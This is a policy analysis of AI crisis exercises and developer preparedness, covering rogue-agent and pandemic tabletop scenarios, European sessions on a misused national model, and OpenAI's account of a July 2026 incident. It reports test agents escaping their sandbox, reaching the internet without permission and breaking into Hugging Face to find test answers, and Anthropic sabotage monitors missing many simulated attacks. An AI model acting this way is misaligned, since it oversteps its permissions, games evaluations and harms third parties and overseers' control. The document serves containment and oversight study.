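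Many of the machines come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to take part. Compromised software may also ignore an instruction to stop, so some players wanted a physical switch in each machine. Two groups that looked back at what the country should have prepared raised concerns about security and civil rights, and about whether so many companies could fit such switches. A switch that lets officials stop every delivery van in a city would also be a good target for another attacker.

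The players had a similar problem with infrastructure. They wanted to take the most vulnerable facilities offline before the agents reached them, but they had no list of those facilities. They fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. A category as broad as energy is little help in deciding which substation to disconnect.

This kind of shutdown differs from containing a deployed model, which a developer can stop at the source by withdrawing it. In Robot Insurgency, the agents were already loose and nobody in the room could withdraw them, so the players were trying to switch off the things the agents might seize.

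Whether anyone could have done so depends on where the agents' model was running, which Smith and colleagues leave open. Many AI agents are fairly small programs that send each question to a model on its developer's servers. If the rogue agents worked like this, the developer could have stopped them by cutting off their accounts, and the most useful thing the committee could have done was to find out whose model it was and telephone the company. If the agents carried their own copies of the model's files, as their spread through global systems seems to imply, no company could have recalled them, just as none can recall a released open-weight model. An official considering an electromagnetic pulse would want to know which kind of agent it was before almost anything else.

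The players asked for a way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, mainly so they could choose a diplomatic response. Tracing would also help contain the agent, since the developer may have an identical copy to study, records of how the model behaves and knowledge of where else it is running.

They also wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of an AI agent and analyse it fast enough to help. Many observed that the people with the necessary skills mostly work for private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with the leading developers. Others thought it could build its own team. In either case, officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the agents were doing. CISA's 2024 exercises had produced useful contacts at companies, but having contacts doesn't oblige experts to work for the government at short notice, or settle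 who pays and who may see the model's files.

Relying on a developer is even harder if its own model caused the attack. The company would be the best source of expertise and also the defendant in any lawsuit over the 26 deaths. Its engineers might be willing to help while its lawyers told them to say little. The players did not face this problem because nobody represented a company.

### A suspected loss of control at an AI company

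The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) briefly describes a simulation that the think tank ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. It took place alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies, which drew people from government, industry, universities and research organisations. Participants first heard about the institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures, and then took on roles in a fictional crisis.

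The crisis started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a company developing frontier models. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally a hint that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, or foreign powers such as China. They had to judge incomplete information and coordinate a response as the situation changed.

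This starting point is more useful for studying containment than a worldwide attack, because when a company may have lost control of a model, there may still be time to switch it off. Officials would have to decide how much evidence justifies intervening, and whether to inform the company, question it or order it to stop. Somani and colleagues had found no agreed threshold for intervening. The institute says its teams grappled with how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the problem, and where the legal and ethical limits lay, but it does not report what they chose.

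One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that a plan covering all of them seemed impossible. He was roughly right that no plan existed. CISA had published its playbook three months earlier, but that document is a guide to reporting cyber incidents and would not have helped the CIA decide what to do about an AI company that might have lost control of its model. A plan for every possible scenario is unnecessary, however. A short procedure for one recurring task, such as confirming with a developer within an hour whether it still controls a named model, would have been useful at the start of this scenario and in both turns of Robot Insurgency.

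The institute concluded that existing ways of managing crises may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. It offered little evidence for this beyond the impressions of those present, and did not report how many people played, how long they took or where they got stuck. The scenario also combined a possible loss of control, foreign interference, vulnerable infrastructure and a Chinese breakthrough in a single workshop. A team facing all four would probably feel overwhelmed, and it would be impossible to tell which one caused the trouble. An exercise limited to the possible loss of control would have better tested whether officials could contain a model.

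### A virus that outlasts the model

In a second RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, switching off the model could not have ended the emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, about 12 in each, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus generated with AI that causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

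A faster shutdown reduces the harm a model does while it is running, but a virus spreads by itself. If cases double every five days and doctors detect the outbreak ten days sooner, the response begins with a quarter as many cases. Withdrawing the model ten days sooner would not change the number of cases in this outbreak, but it may stop another group from designing the next virus, unless that group already has the design or its own copy of the model.

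According to RAND's summary, the players' recommendations depended on several disputed questions. One was whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Another was whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or changes them altogether. The players also discussed when the United States should escalate or threaten retaliation, and how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress.

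The first two questions are closely linked. If AI mainly speeds up work that skilled teams could already do, the number of dangerous groups is fairly small, intelligence agencies may know many of them, and watching them makes sense. If AI instead lets people with little training make a virus, there is no useful list of suspects. Restricting the model then looks better, although that also affects vaccine researchers and doesn't stop groups that run an open-weight or stolen model.

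According to the summary, participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of the technology and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. All of these would help a government detect a threat early, and none would restrict a model. However, RAND presents them only as examples, and the summary contains no conclusion on models versus people.

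The ranking does not establish that the players had given up on containing the AI in favour of resilience. Early warning is valuable whether or not a government also restricts models, so a player could rank it first and still want the model withdrawn immediately. Similarly, hardening a power station was useful to the Robot Insurgency players whoever had attacked it. The plot also favours early warning, because people who have just heard that a virus is spreading will naturally want a better way to detect viruses. The ranking might well have been different if the story had begun with a developer discovering that its model had given a stranger most of the instructions for making a virus, before anyone had made it.

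The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) held an exercise for senior figures with the Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, people deliberately used AI and biological tools to cause a pandemic. According to NTI's *safeguarding against global catastrophe*, technical experts and counter-terrorism professionals found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning, and the main lesson was that such misuse is a near-term risk. The experts' opinion is some evidence, but they could have given it after reading a two-page description. Playing through the scenario added no evidence that such a pandemic could happen, because the organisers had already assumed it. NTI also had a production company make videos and help shape the story. Vivid material keeps busy people engaged, but it may also make one version of events feel more likely than it is.

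### How the players and the script shaped the findings

Smith and colleagues' breakdown of participants shows that no cabinet members took part in Robot Insurgency. Other people played the National Security Council's principals, who had no way to shut down infected machines in the exercise.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
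| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seven of the 50 players were current or former principals, and two-thirds were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. The table lists no principals in the third run, which had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials. The accompanying text describes two groups with principals in roles they knew first-hand and two that mixed former principals with analysts, which does not match the table's figures for the third run.

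The players' rank matters because much of what they reported was about the limits of government. Someone who has run a department may know of a little-used legal power or remember how long the lawyers took last time, while a junior analyst may know more about AI but not whom the Treasury would call. When a group made up mostly of analysts says that the government lacks an option, the option may exist but be unknown to everyone present.

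For example, the players lacked an infrastructure list and fell back on sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of CISA. RAND invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, but its report does not name Homeland Security among them. A CISA official might have produced a better list or confirmed that none exists, and either would have been more useful than the players' uncertainty.

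The best-supported findings came from all four groups, which struggled with attribution, wanted a targeted shutdown, doubted that the government could carry one out and said they would need China's help against a rogue agent. The agreement between the analysts in run 3 and the officials in run 4 suggests that these results don't depend much on rank. The concerns about trusted communications, public messaging and civil rights are less well supported, because each came from one or two groups and could easily reflect who happened to attend. Smith and colleagues seldom say which group raised which point, so readers can't check whether the officials saw the problem differently.

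RAND also looked for people with an interest in the subject. It began with offices that work on AI, added agencies with security responsibilities, and then followed recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to recruit players, but they were probably readier than a real committee to believe in a rogue AI. They also knew that the exercise was about AGI, which was a strong hint about the culprit. Officials in a real crisis would have no such hint, and might spend days suspecting China and criminal gangs before anyone senior seriously considered a rogue AI.

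The script had at least as much influence. The organisers withheld the culprit's identity and made attribution one of the first turn's decisions. Their outline of that turn already had the government considering military options against states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. Unsurprisingly, players then talked about attribution, China and shutdowns. RAND says it chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible harm is so large. Several of the work's philanthropic donors also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

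In the second turn, the organisers told the players who was responsible, because the story could not have moved on otherwise. This skipped the task that players had named as their greatest need. A real investigation might take a month, or end with agencies disagreeing. The exercise is good evidence that officials would want a quick answer, but it did not test how quickly they could get one.

The facilitator and the time limit also influence what players decide. The facilitator chairs the meeting, asks the questions and guides players through courses of action that the organisers supply and present as the work of the players' staffs. Thirteen players sharing two hours have about nine minutes each, even without briefings, so they will mostly choose among the options they are given. For the group to adopt an option the organisers left out, such as asking a developer to revoke the agents' accounts,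 a player has to think of it and persuade the others within minutes.

RAND also adjusted the scenario and the courses of action slightly between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. This improved the exercise but made the runs harder to compare, because the fourth group answered slightly different questions from the first.

RAND uses the exercises to discover which questions matter in a problem that nobody yet understands well, and a mixed group of analysts and officials is reasonable for that purpose. It says that it will judge the best policies for a scenario only after enough runs. Most of these objections would be serious if RAND had presented its results as measurements. It would be a mistake to quote its list of missing capabilities as an audit of what the US government can do.

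The need for technical judgement from companies seems to be more than a product of the Robot Insurgency plot, because it also arose in an exercise with a different plot. In Two Moonshots, the first scenario on which RAND published a report, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year, and a US company says it has already done so. That outline includes no rogue agent, yet the players again wanted technical judgement that the government would have to get from companies. The themes Girven lists from its six runs include credible technical checks, a way for government to work with the leading developers, and fast analysis of AI threats. The shared format may explain some of the overlap, since every Day After exercise gives a room of generalists two hours to deal with a technical crisis.

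RAND plans further runs in which players may have fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure, or receive a finished playbook to criticise. If it assigned groups at random and changed only one of these conditions at a time, it could start to learn which preparations alter decisions. For containment, the most informative change would be to add a player as the developer's chief executive, with a working off switch, a list of hospitals that depend on the model and a legal department that advises against shutting it down. The committee would then have to persuade or compel the chief executive to act. Before the session, RAND could ask a real developer to time a shutdown on a test system and use the measured time in the scenario.

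## Three European governments and a misused national model, 2026

Since Robot Insurgency, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have played through a crisis in which the developer was a domestic company and their own government had helped fund the model. The players in Robot Insurgency had no developer they could call. RAND's European arm developed the new exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and published the findings in July 2026.

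Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The sessions followed the "Day After" method, with two scripted turns of discussion. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. The developer still controls the model, which nobody has hacked, and can close accounts, add filters or withdraw it. The government can press the developer to do so.

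In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, equally capable and with few safety constraints. Nobody can recall it, so the government can no longer influence the attacks through FlowGPT's developer.

A state-backed European model is a plausible premise. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a growing political case for European models, such as those of the French company Mistral, because Washington can unilaterally cut off access to US models. It considers full technological independence unattainable, but expects European governments to gradually move their national security data to home-grown systems.

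### Deciding whether it is a crisis

Players in all three sessions struggled to decide when the attacks had become a national crisis. Existing agencies routinely handle cyberattacks on companies and hospitals, so an increase in speed and volume gives a cabinet no obvious moment to take over. According to RAND, players had no clear trigger and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

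Proof that the attackers used AI would be a poor trigger, because it would nearly always be present. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) recommends that policymakers assume attackers use AI and ask how much capability it adds and what effects it has. The Forum considers the lack of evidence on actual misuse the most serious gap in governance. Most work over the past three years has assessed what models can do, much of it before release.

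A government could count serious attacks instead, but it would need to know the normal number. Suppose a country averages 40 serious attacks a week and the attacks occur independently. Chance alone will push the count to 50 or more in about 7 per cent of weeks, or three to four times a year, and to 60 or more only about once in ten years. If criminals then start using a new model and the average rises by a third, to 53, a threshold of 50 will usually detect the change within a week or two, but a threshold of 60 will take more than five weeks on average.

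The government could use both numbers. At 50, officials would meet and ask the developer for its records, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. At 60, the cabinet would meet with the power to restrict the model. A single attack that closed several hospitals would need a separate trigger, since it would barely change the count.

Even a precise threshold leaves room for argument. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block joint action. They want states to settle well beforehand who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. In the example, a ministry that would rather avoid a crisis could define "serious" attacks narrowly. The threshold would work better if the cyber agency counted the attacks and the cabinet had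 to meet whenever the count reached the agreed number.

### The state as investor and regulator

The players' government had a reason to avoid calling the situation a crisis. Ministers could not act against FlowGPT's developer without admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of harming a company they had treated as a strategic asset.

The harm from a restriction is easier to see than the benefits. It falls on one well-known company and the ministers who funded it, while the victims of the attacks are scattered, and many will never learn which model the criminals used. The ministers could easily find respectable reasons to wait, such as a further test or a filter that the developer promises for next week. A government is supposed to overrule a private developer that wants to delay for commercial reasons, but here the government shares those reasons.

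The problem grows as the model spreads. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, warns that in the American market, a monopoly at any layer of the AI industry may weaken the government's power to protect national security if one provider becomes too big to fail (CNAS 2026). A state that deliberately builds up a national champion is moving towards the same position. If ministries, banks and hospitals all run on FlowGPT, withdrawing it disrupts them too, and the best substitute may be one of the American models the state wanted to stop depending on.

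However, public money also gives the state leverage over the company. RAND says governments could use funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. A funding agreement could require the developer to report serious misuse within hours, preserve the relevant records for inspectors and restrict the model on a named official's order. The government should write these terms into the agreement before it pays. Once a crisis begins, a threat to withdraw funding is hard to believe, because withdrawal would damage the asset ministers are trying to save.

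The government could also take the decision to restrict the model away from the ministry that invested in the company. An independent regulator or the national cyber agency could impose a temporary limit, which the cabinet could lift only publicly. The conflict of interest would remain because the cabinet appoints and funds the regulator. But a minister who wanted to protect the company would have to overturn a decision in public, which is harder than quietly postponing one.

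Senior officials in the sessions recognised the conflict, which the organisers had written into the story, but the sessions did not show how much it would delay them. To measure that, RAND could run the scenario with several groups in each country, tell half the groups that the developer is foreign, and compare how soon each group recommends a restriction. RAND's summary does not report whether any of the three cabinets decided to restrict FlowGPT.

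### Relying on the developer's word

Players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves. They relied on the developer's own risk assessments, which were voluntary and might be biased, and on whatever else the company chose to share. To address this, RAND proposes structured information sharing between developers and government, and independent technical capacity to evaluate models.

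Neither remedy can replace the other. A government team with access to FlowGPT could test whether it finds weaknesses in hospital software or writes working attack code, but only the developer's records would show how many criminals were using the model and how many accounts they had opened. If officials had the records but no evaluators, they would see suspicious requests without knowing how much the answers had helped.

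They would need both in order to choose a remedy. If a few dozen accounts are responsible, the developer can close them and leave other customers alone. If criminals open new accounts as fast as the developer closes them, it may have to filter the model's answers to everyone or admit only approved users.

Some governments are building technical capacity. The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that Britain planned to work on AI security with countries including France, Germany and Canada.

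The three countries in the exercises seem to have started from different positions. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, France was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up an institute. Grimm wrote in a June 2026 blog post, *Getting frontier access*, that Germany's National Security Council had announced the institute the day before. CEPA does not list a Dutch institute, although the EU belongs to the network.

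France also has Mistral, so French officials may have found the conflict of interest more familiar than Dutch officials did. But RAND's summary combines the results of the three sessions, so it does not show whether France's earlier start on testing, or Germany's plans for it, affected the discussion.

The exercise is weaker evidence about disclosure. RAND describes the players as senior government officials and does not mention any developers taking part. If none did, the organisers wrote everything "the developer" said, and any information it held back was information they had left out of the script. Someone from a real developer could have told the players how quickly staff can trace a group of related accounts and what the company is legally allowed to hand over.

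The UK institute has an interest in the finding about independent testing, because it provides that service. The finding is still credible. The players in RAND's US exercises also wanted technical judgement that only companies could provide. Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without an exercise, pointing out that developers' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

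### When the open-weight model arrives

The second turn weakens the case for restricting FlowGPT, because criminals can switch to the new model. In an invented example, criminals use FlowGPT for 1,000 attacks a week and a restriction would block 900 of them. If a share s of the blocked attackers moves to the open-weight model and does equally well with it, then

attacks prevented per week = 900 × (1 − s).

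In the first turn, no attackers have switched (s is zero), and the restriction prevents 900 attacks a week. If two-thirds of the attackers switch, it prevents 300, and if nine-tenths switch, only 90. The burden on honest customers stays the same throughout. A cabinet could therefore be right to restrict the model in the first turn and to lift the restriction in the second.

Switching takes time, though, because criminals have to find hardware that can run the new model and adapt their tools to it. If this takes three weeks, the restriction prevents about 2,700 attacks, even if every attacker eventually switches. Defenders could use those weeks to repair the most exposed systems.

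The organisers may have made the exercise easier than a real crisis by giving players a first turn without a rival. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. *After Mythos*, a US policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the US frontier, and Chinese companies release many of their models as open-weight. If both estimates are right, a European national model would have little or no lead over models that criminals can already download. A real crisis could therefore start in the conditions of the second turn, and ministers would have to ask from the start how much a restriction would achieve.

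An evaluation team could help to answer that question by giving FlowGPT and the best open-weight model the same hacking tasks. If FlowGPT completes 60 per cent of them and the open-weight model 55 per cent, a restriction will hardly slow a criminal who can run the latter. If the open-weight model completes only 15 per cent, the restriction is much more useful. The team doesn't need the developer's cooperation if it can use FlowGPT as an ordinary customer.

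Once the rival is available, the government has to rely more on protecting the systems that criminals attack. Players found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they could not decide which to protect first. As with the list of facilities that the Robot Insurgency players wanted, RAND does not say whether the real agencies lack such an assessment or the scenario did not include one.

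A useful baseline would list which systems attackers can reach from the internet, which run software with known flaws, who operates them, and who would be harmed if they failed. Agencies could compile it without waiting for better AI evaluations. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, observes that AI has made attacks easier to launch, but most attacks on Europe still exploit long-known weaknesses. Fixing these would help defenders whichever model the attackers used. The list would also be useful to attackers, so the agency that keeps it would have to protect it.

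Players' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. These measures can conflict, because a hospital's security team might want to use FlowGPT to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a full shutdown would prevent that. Criminals can download the rival model the same evening, while the hospital may need weeks to get approval for different software. A shutdown in the second turn could hurt defenders more than attackers. The developer could avoid this by letting approved defenders keep using FlowGPT.

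The government's best chance to contain the rival model itself was before its release, and it would have needed help from whichever country the developer was in. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes that developers release models more openly only as they demonstrate that the models are safe.

### Help from other governments

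Both models could cause harm across borders, so players wanted international cooperation. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted countries or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Broad sharing warns more potential victims, but it may also reveal to attackers how much the government knows and give other criminals ideas. Officials could send everyone a list of software to repair and share the methods used to misuse FlowGPT only with trusted countries.

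RAND reports that negotiations were too slow during the crisis and that participants wanted international frameworks that governments could activate quickly. In each session, officials played a single cabinet, so they probably had no real foreign counterparts to negotiate with. If so, the slowness came from the script or from the players' own experience. Senior officials know a lot about how long such talks take, but the exercise did not measure it.

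Europe already has procedures for large cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency tested them on 10 and 11 June 2026 in Cyber Europe, an exercise with more than 5,000 participants from governments, EU bodies and industry. In the scenario, described in Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, attackers halt cargo in ports and strand trains at borders. The exercise was the first test of the EU's updated plan for coordinating such a crisis and of its Cybersecurity Reserve, which supplies outside specialists to countries under attack.

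These arrangements would help with the damage from FlowGPT, since a disabled port needs much the same help whether or not the attackers used AI. But they focus on the victims, and a country under attack also needs a way to reach the developer. If criminals used a French model against Dutch ports, the Dutch government would want someone in Paris who could get the model restricted that day, while the French government would have money in the company. RAND could test this by having the French and Dutch groups play at the same time and negotiate with each other.

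Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) uses earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. It recommends technical authority, trusted information and private channels between states and companies. Such channels are easy to set up in advance, and a Dutch official who already knew whom to call at the developer would not have to wait for a treaty.

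### Six recommended preparations

RAND attributes six priorities to the participants. The sessions are good evidence that officials felt each of these gaps, but any conclusion about whether the proposed remedies would work is mostly inference.

| Preparation | What happened in play | What the sessions could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds agreed in advance | Players spent time debating what they were facing | Whether a written threshold would have ended the debate |
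| Systematic reviews of cyber defences | Players could not decide which systems to protect first | Whether agencies could finish such a review and keep it current |
| Independent capacity to evaluate AI | Players had only the developer's account of the risks | Whether a government team would have found the answer in time |
| Targeted crisis communications | Players preferred specific advice to broad warnings or silence | Whether the recipients would have followed the advice |
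| International frameworks that activate quickly | Players found negotiations too slow | Whether other governments would have kept to them |
| Structured information from developers | Players depended on what the developer chose to share | Whether funding conditions would have produced fuller disclosure |

The exercise most directly supports the threshold, because the players lost time without one. It offers the least support for the claim about funding conditions, because nobody had to get a reluctant company to honour a contract. Targeted communication is sensible and inexpensive, but it depends on the review of cyber defences, because a government must know which hospitals are most exposed before it can send them useful instructions.

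All three countries played the same scenario, so their agreement does not show that these are the best preparations for other AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national scenarios FEMA used to work out what capabilities the US needed concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. A scenario about criminal hackers will similarly produce a list strong on cyber defence.

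Players also saw the crisis as a chance to make lasting improvements, because it brought attention, money and political will. Institutions are often built this way, but this can lead a government to prepare mainly for the crisis it has just had. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing capabilities by how they perform across many different scenarios. Their pilot study covers loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks.

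The pilot points to the value of containing a model's deployment, which RAND's six priorities leave out. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for measures that help in many scenarios without backfiring, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When they counted only measures effective enough to stop the chain of harm, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability they rated. The figures are tentative because the team assigned the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice.

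RAND's priorities would mostly help a government understand a crisis and coordinate its response. They do not include a tested ability to restrict or withdraw a model. The exercise was unlikely to reveal a need for that ability, because players only had to recommend a restriction and nobody had to carry it out.

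## What AI companies rehearse, and OpenAI's response to its July 2026 incident

The people who would restrict a dangerous model mostly work for its developer, so it matters whether developers practise. OpenAI promised yearly drills in 2023 and dropped the promise 16 months later. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test. OpenAI's account of its response gives real times for detecting the break-in, deciding how to respond and stopping it, which none of the government exercises produced.

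### OpenAI's yearly drill

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from its models, in December 2023. The framework put a new Preparedness team in charge of "safety drills". A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, would call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI hoped practice would build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to learn whether its planned responses would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture.

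Commercial pressure is worth testing, and the government exercises mostly left it out. A company can test it by including its own head of sales and the real list of customers who would lose service. OpenAI's promise was loose, though, because the yearly minimum was only a recommendation and the chief executive or a deputy had the final say on each drill unless the board overruled them. OpenAI also didn't specify whether staff would operate real systems or only discuss what they would do.

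The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions drills only in its list of changes. OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and turn to "continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The company kept a fast track for taking urgent cases to the Safety Advisory Group and still had security staff on call around the clock.

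The change is defensible because a red team can attack a filter every week, while the lessons of a yearly drill may go out of date within months at a company that keeps releasing new models. The 2025 framework also suggests some measurements like those taken in a timed drill, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards.

But red-teaming mainly tests the safeguard, while a drill tests what people do after the safeguard fails. Before the July incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agents. The agents got out anyway, and the outcome then depended on how quickly people noticed and what they decided.

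In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for specific legal duties such as those in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Its section on critical safety incidents covers the process from detecting them to reporting them outside the company. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and in August 2026 it announced that it would revise that framework.

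### Promises and grades at other companies

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, Anthropic also promised to write and rehearse procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model has become too capable, a security breach involving a model's files, and severe misuse of a deployed model. The procedures for misuse would include restricting access if milder measures failed. Rehearsing them would come close to an exercise in containing a dangerous deployed model, but the policy didn't specify how often to hold rehearsals, and Anthropic could have kept the promise by holding only a discussion.

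Anthropic withdrew a related promise in February 2026, when it published version 3.0. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can still rehearse a pause it no longer promises to make, but the rehearsal would be less realistic because staff would have no rule to apply and would have to argue about whether to pause at all.

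Anthropic has published results from a test of how well it can detect misbehaviour, which is one part of an emergency response. It uses AI systems to watch other AI systems for sabotage, and it tested these monitors on 40 simulated attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the monitors caught half of the malicious behaviour, that 20 of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and that only eight were caught every time.

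The remaining 12 attacks must have been caught between one and nine times each. If each attack went through ten trials, there were 400 attempts in all, and the monitors caught at least

8 × 10 + 12 × 1 = 92

and at most

8 × 10 + 12 × 9 = 188.

The chance of catching an attack on a single attempt was therefore between 23 and 47 per cent on average. The figure of one half seems to count any attack that the monitors caught at least once in ten tries, which is generous because a real attack may come only once. But Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and clumsier misbehaviour may be easier to catch. The results also don't cover what staff do after an alert.

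Guidelight assessed five companies' published containment plans in August 2026 and graded them out of 5.

| Company | Grade for published containment plan |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 |
| Meta | 0 |

The grades cover only what the companies have made public, so a company with a zero may still have a plan. It may keep the plan private because the details would help an attacker or reveal that only two people can authorise a shutdown. Anthropic received its zero two months after it cut off all customers from two of its models on the US government's order, so it could evidently carry out a shutdown. OpenAI received the highest grade a month after an incident in which it missed several warnings.

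Publishing the plan is still useful. Hospitals and banks can prepare if they know how a developer would withdraw a model, and an investigator can later compare what staff did with what the company had said they would do.

### Rehearsing the political aftermath

Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios in which the public and politicians turn on the industry after a catastrophic event, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October. They expect such an event, and think it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

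The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut down AI but would struggle because many lawmakers understand little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI infrastructure spending, and anyone can already download open-weight models capable of harm. The planning includes some worst-case testing, but Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would seek after a disaster.

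OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". A spokesperson added that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's reply is good evidence that it still holds exercises of some kind, despite the 2025 change to its framework. The wording suggests tabletop exercises. OpenAI gave no date, scenario or result, and it neither confirmed nor denied the political focus, which Curi attributes to unnamed sources.

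A rehearsal of the political aftermath starts after the harm has happened. Executives, lawyers and lobbyists take part, and they produce briefings and draft policies. A shutdown rehearsal is a functional drill and needs the engineers who can take a model off the servers. A company could rehearse the aftermath very well and still not know whether it can withdraw a model from every cloud platform in a day.

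Political planning might help with containment indirectly. A company that has already decided what to tell customers and Congress may admit to an incident sooner, and a legislator who understands the difference between filtering a model and withdrawing it may write a better law. Political planning could also do harm if executives get used to treating an incident as a reputation problem, because they might then choose a quiet investigation over an early shutdown that the public would notice.

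### A test that reached another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could see the models' full abilities. Agents taking the test reached the internet without OpenAI's permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

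Most of the activity in the incident came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part. Because the research model was not deployed, OpenAI had some advantages that it would lack in an emergency with a public model. No customers depended on the research model, and OpenAI could stop it without asking another company to switch off copies.

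OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a detailed chronology, which supplies most of the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
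| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal service has been compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
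| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the research model's family has been shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
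| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version from the same family |

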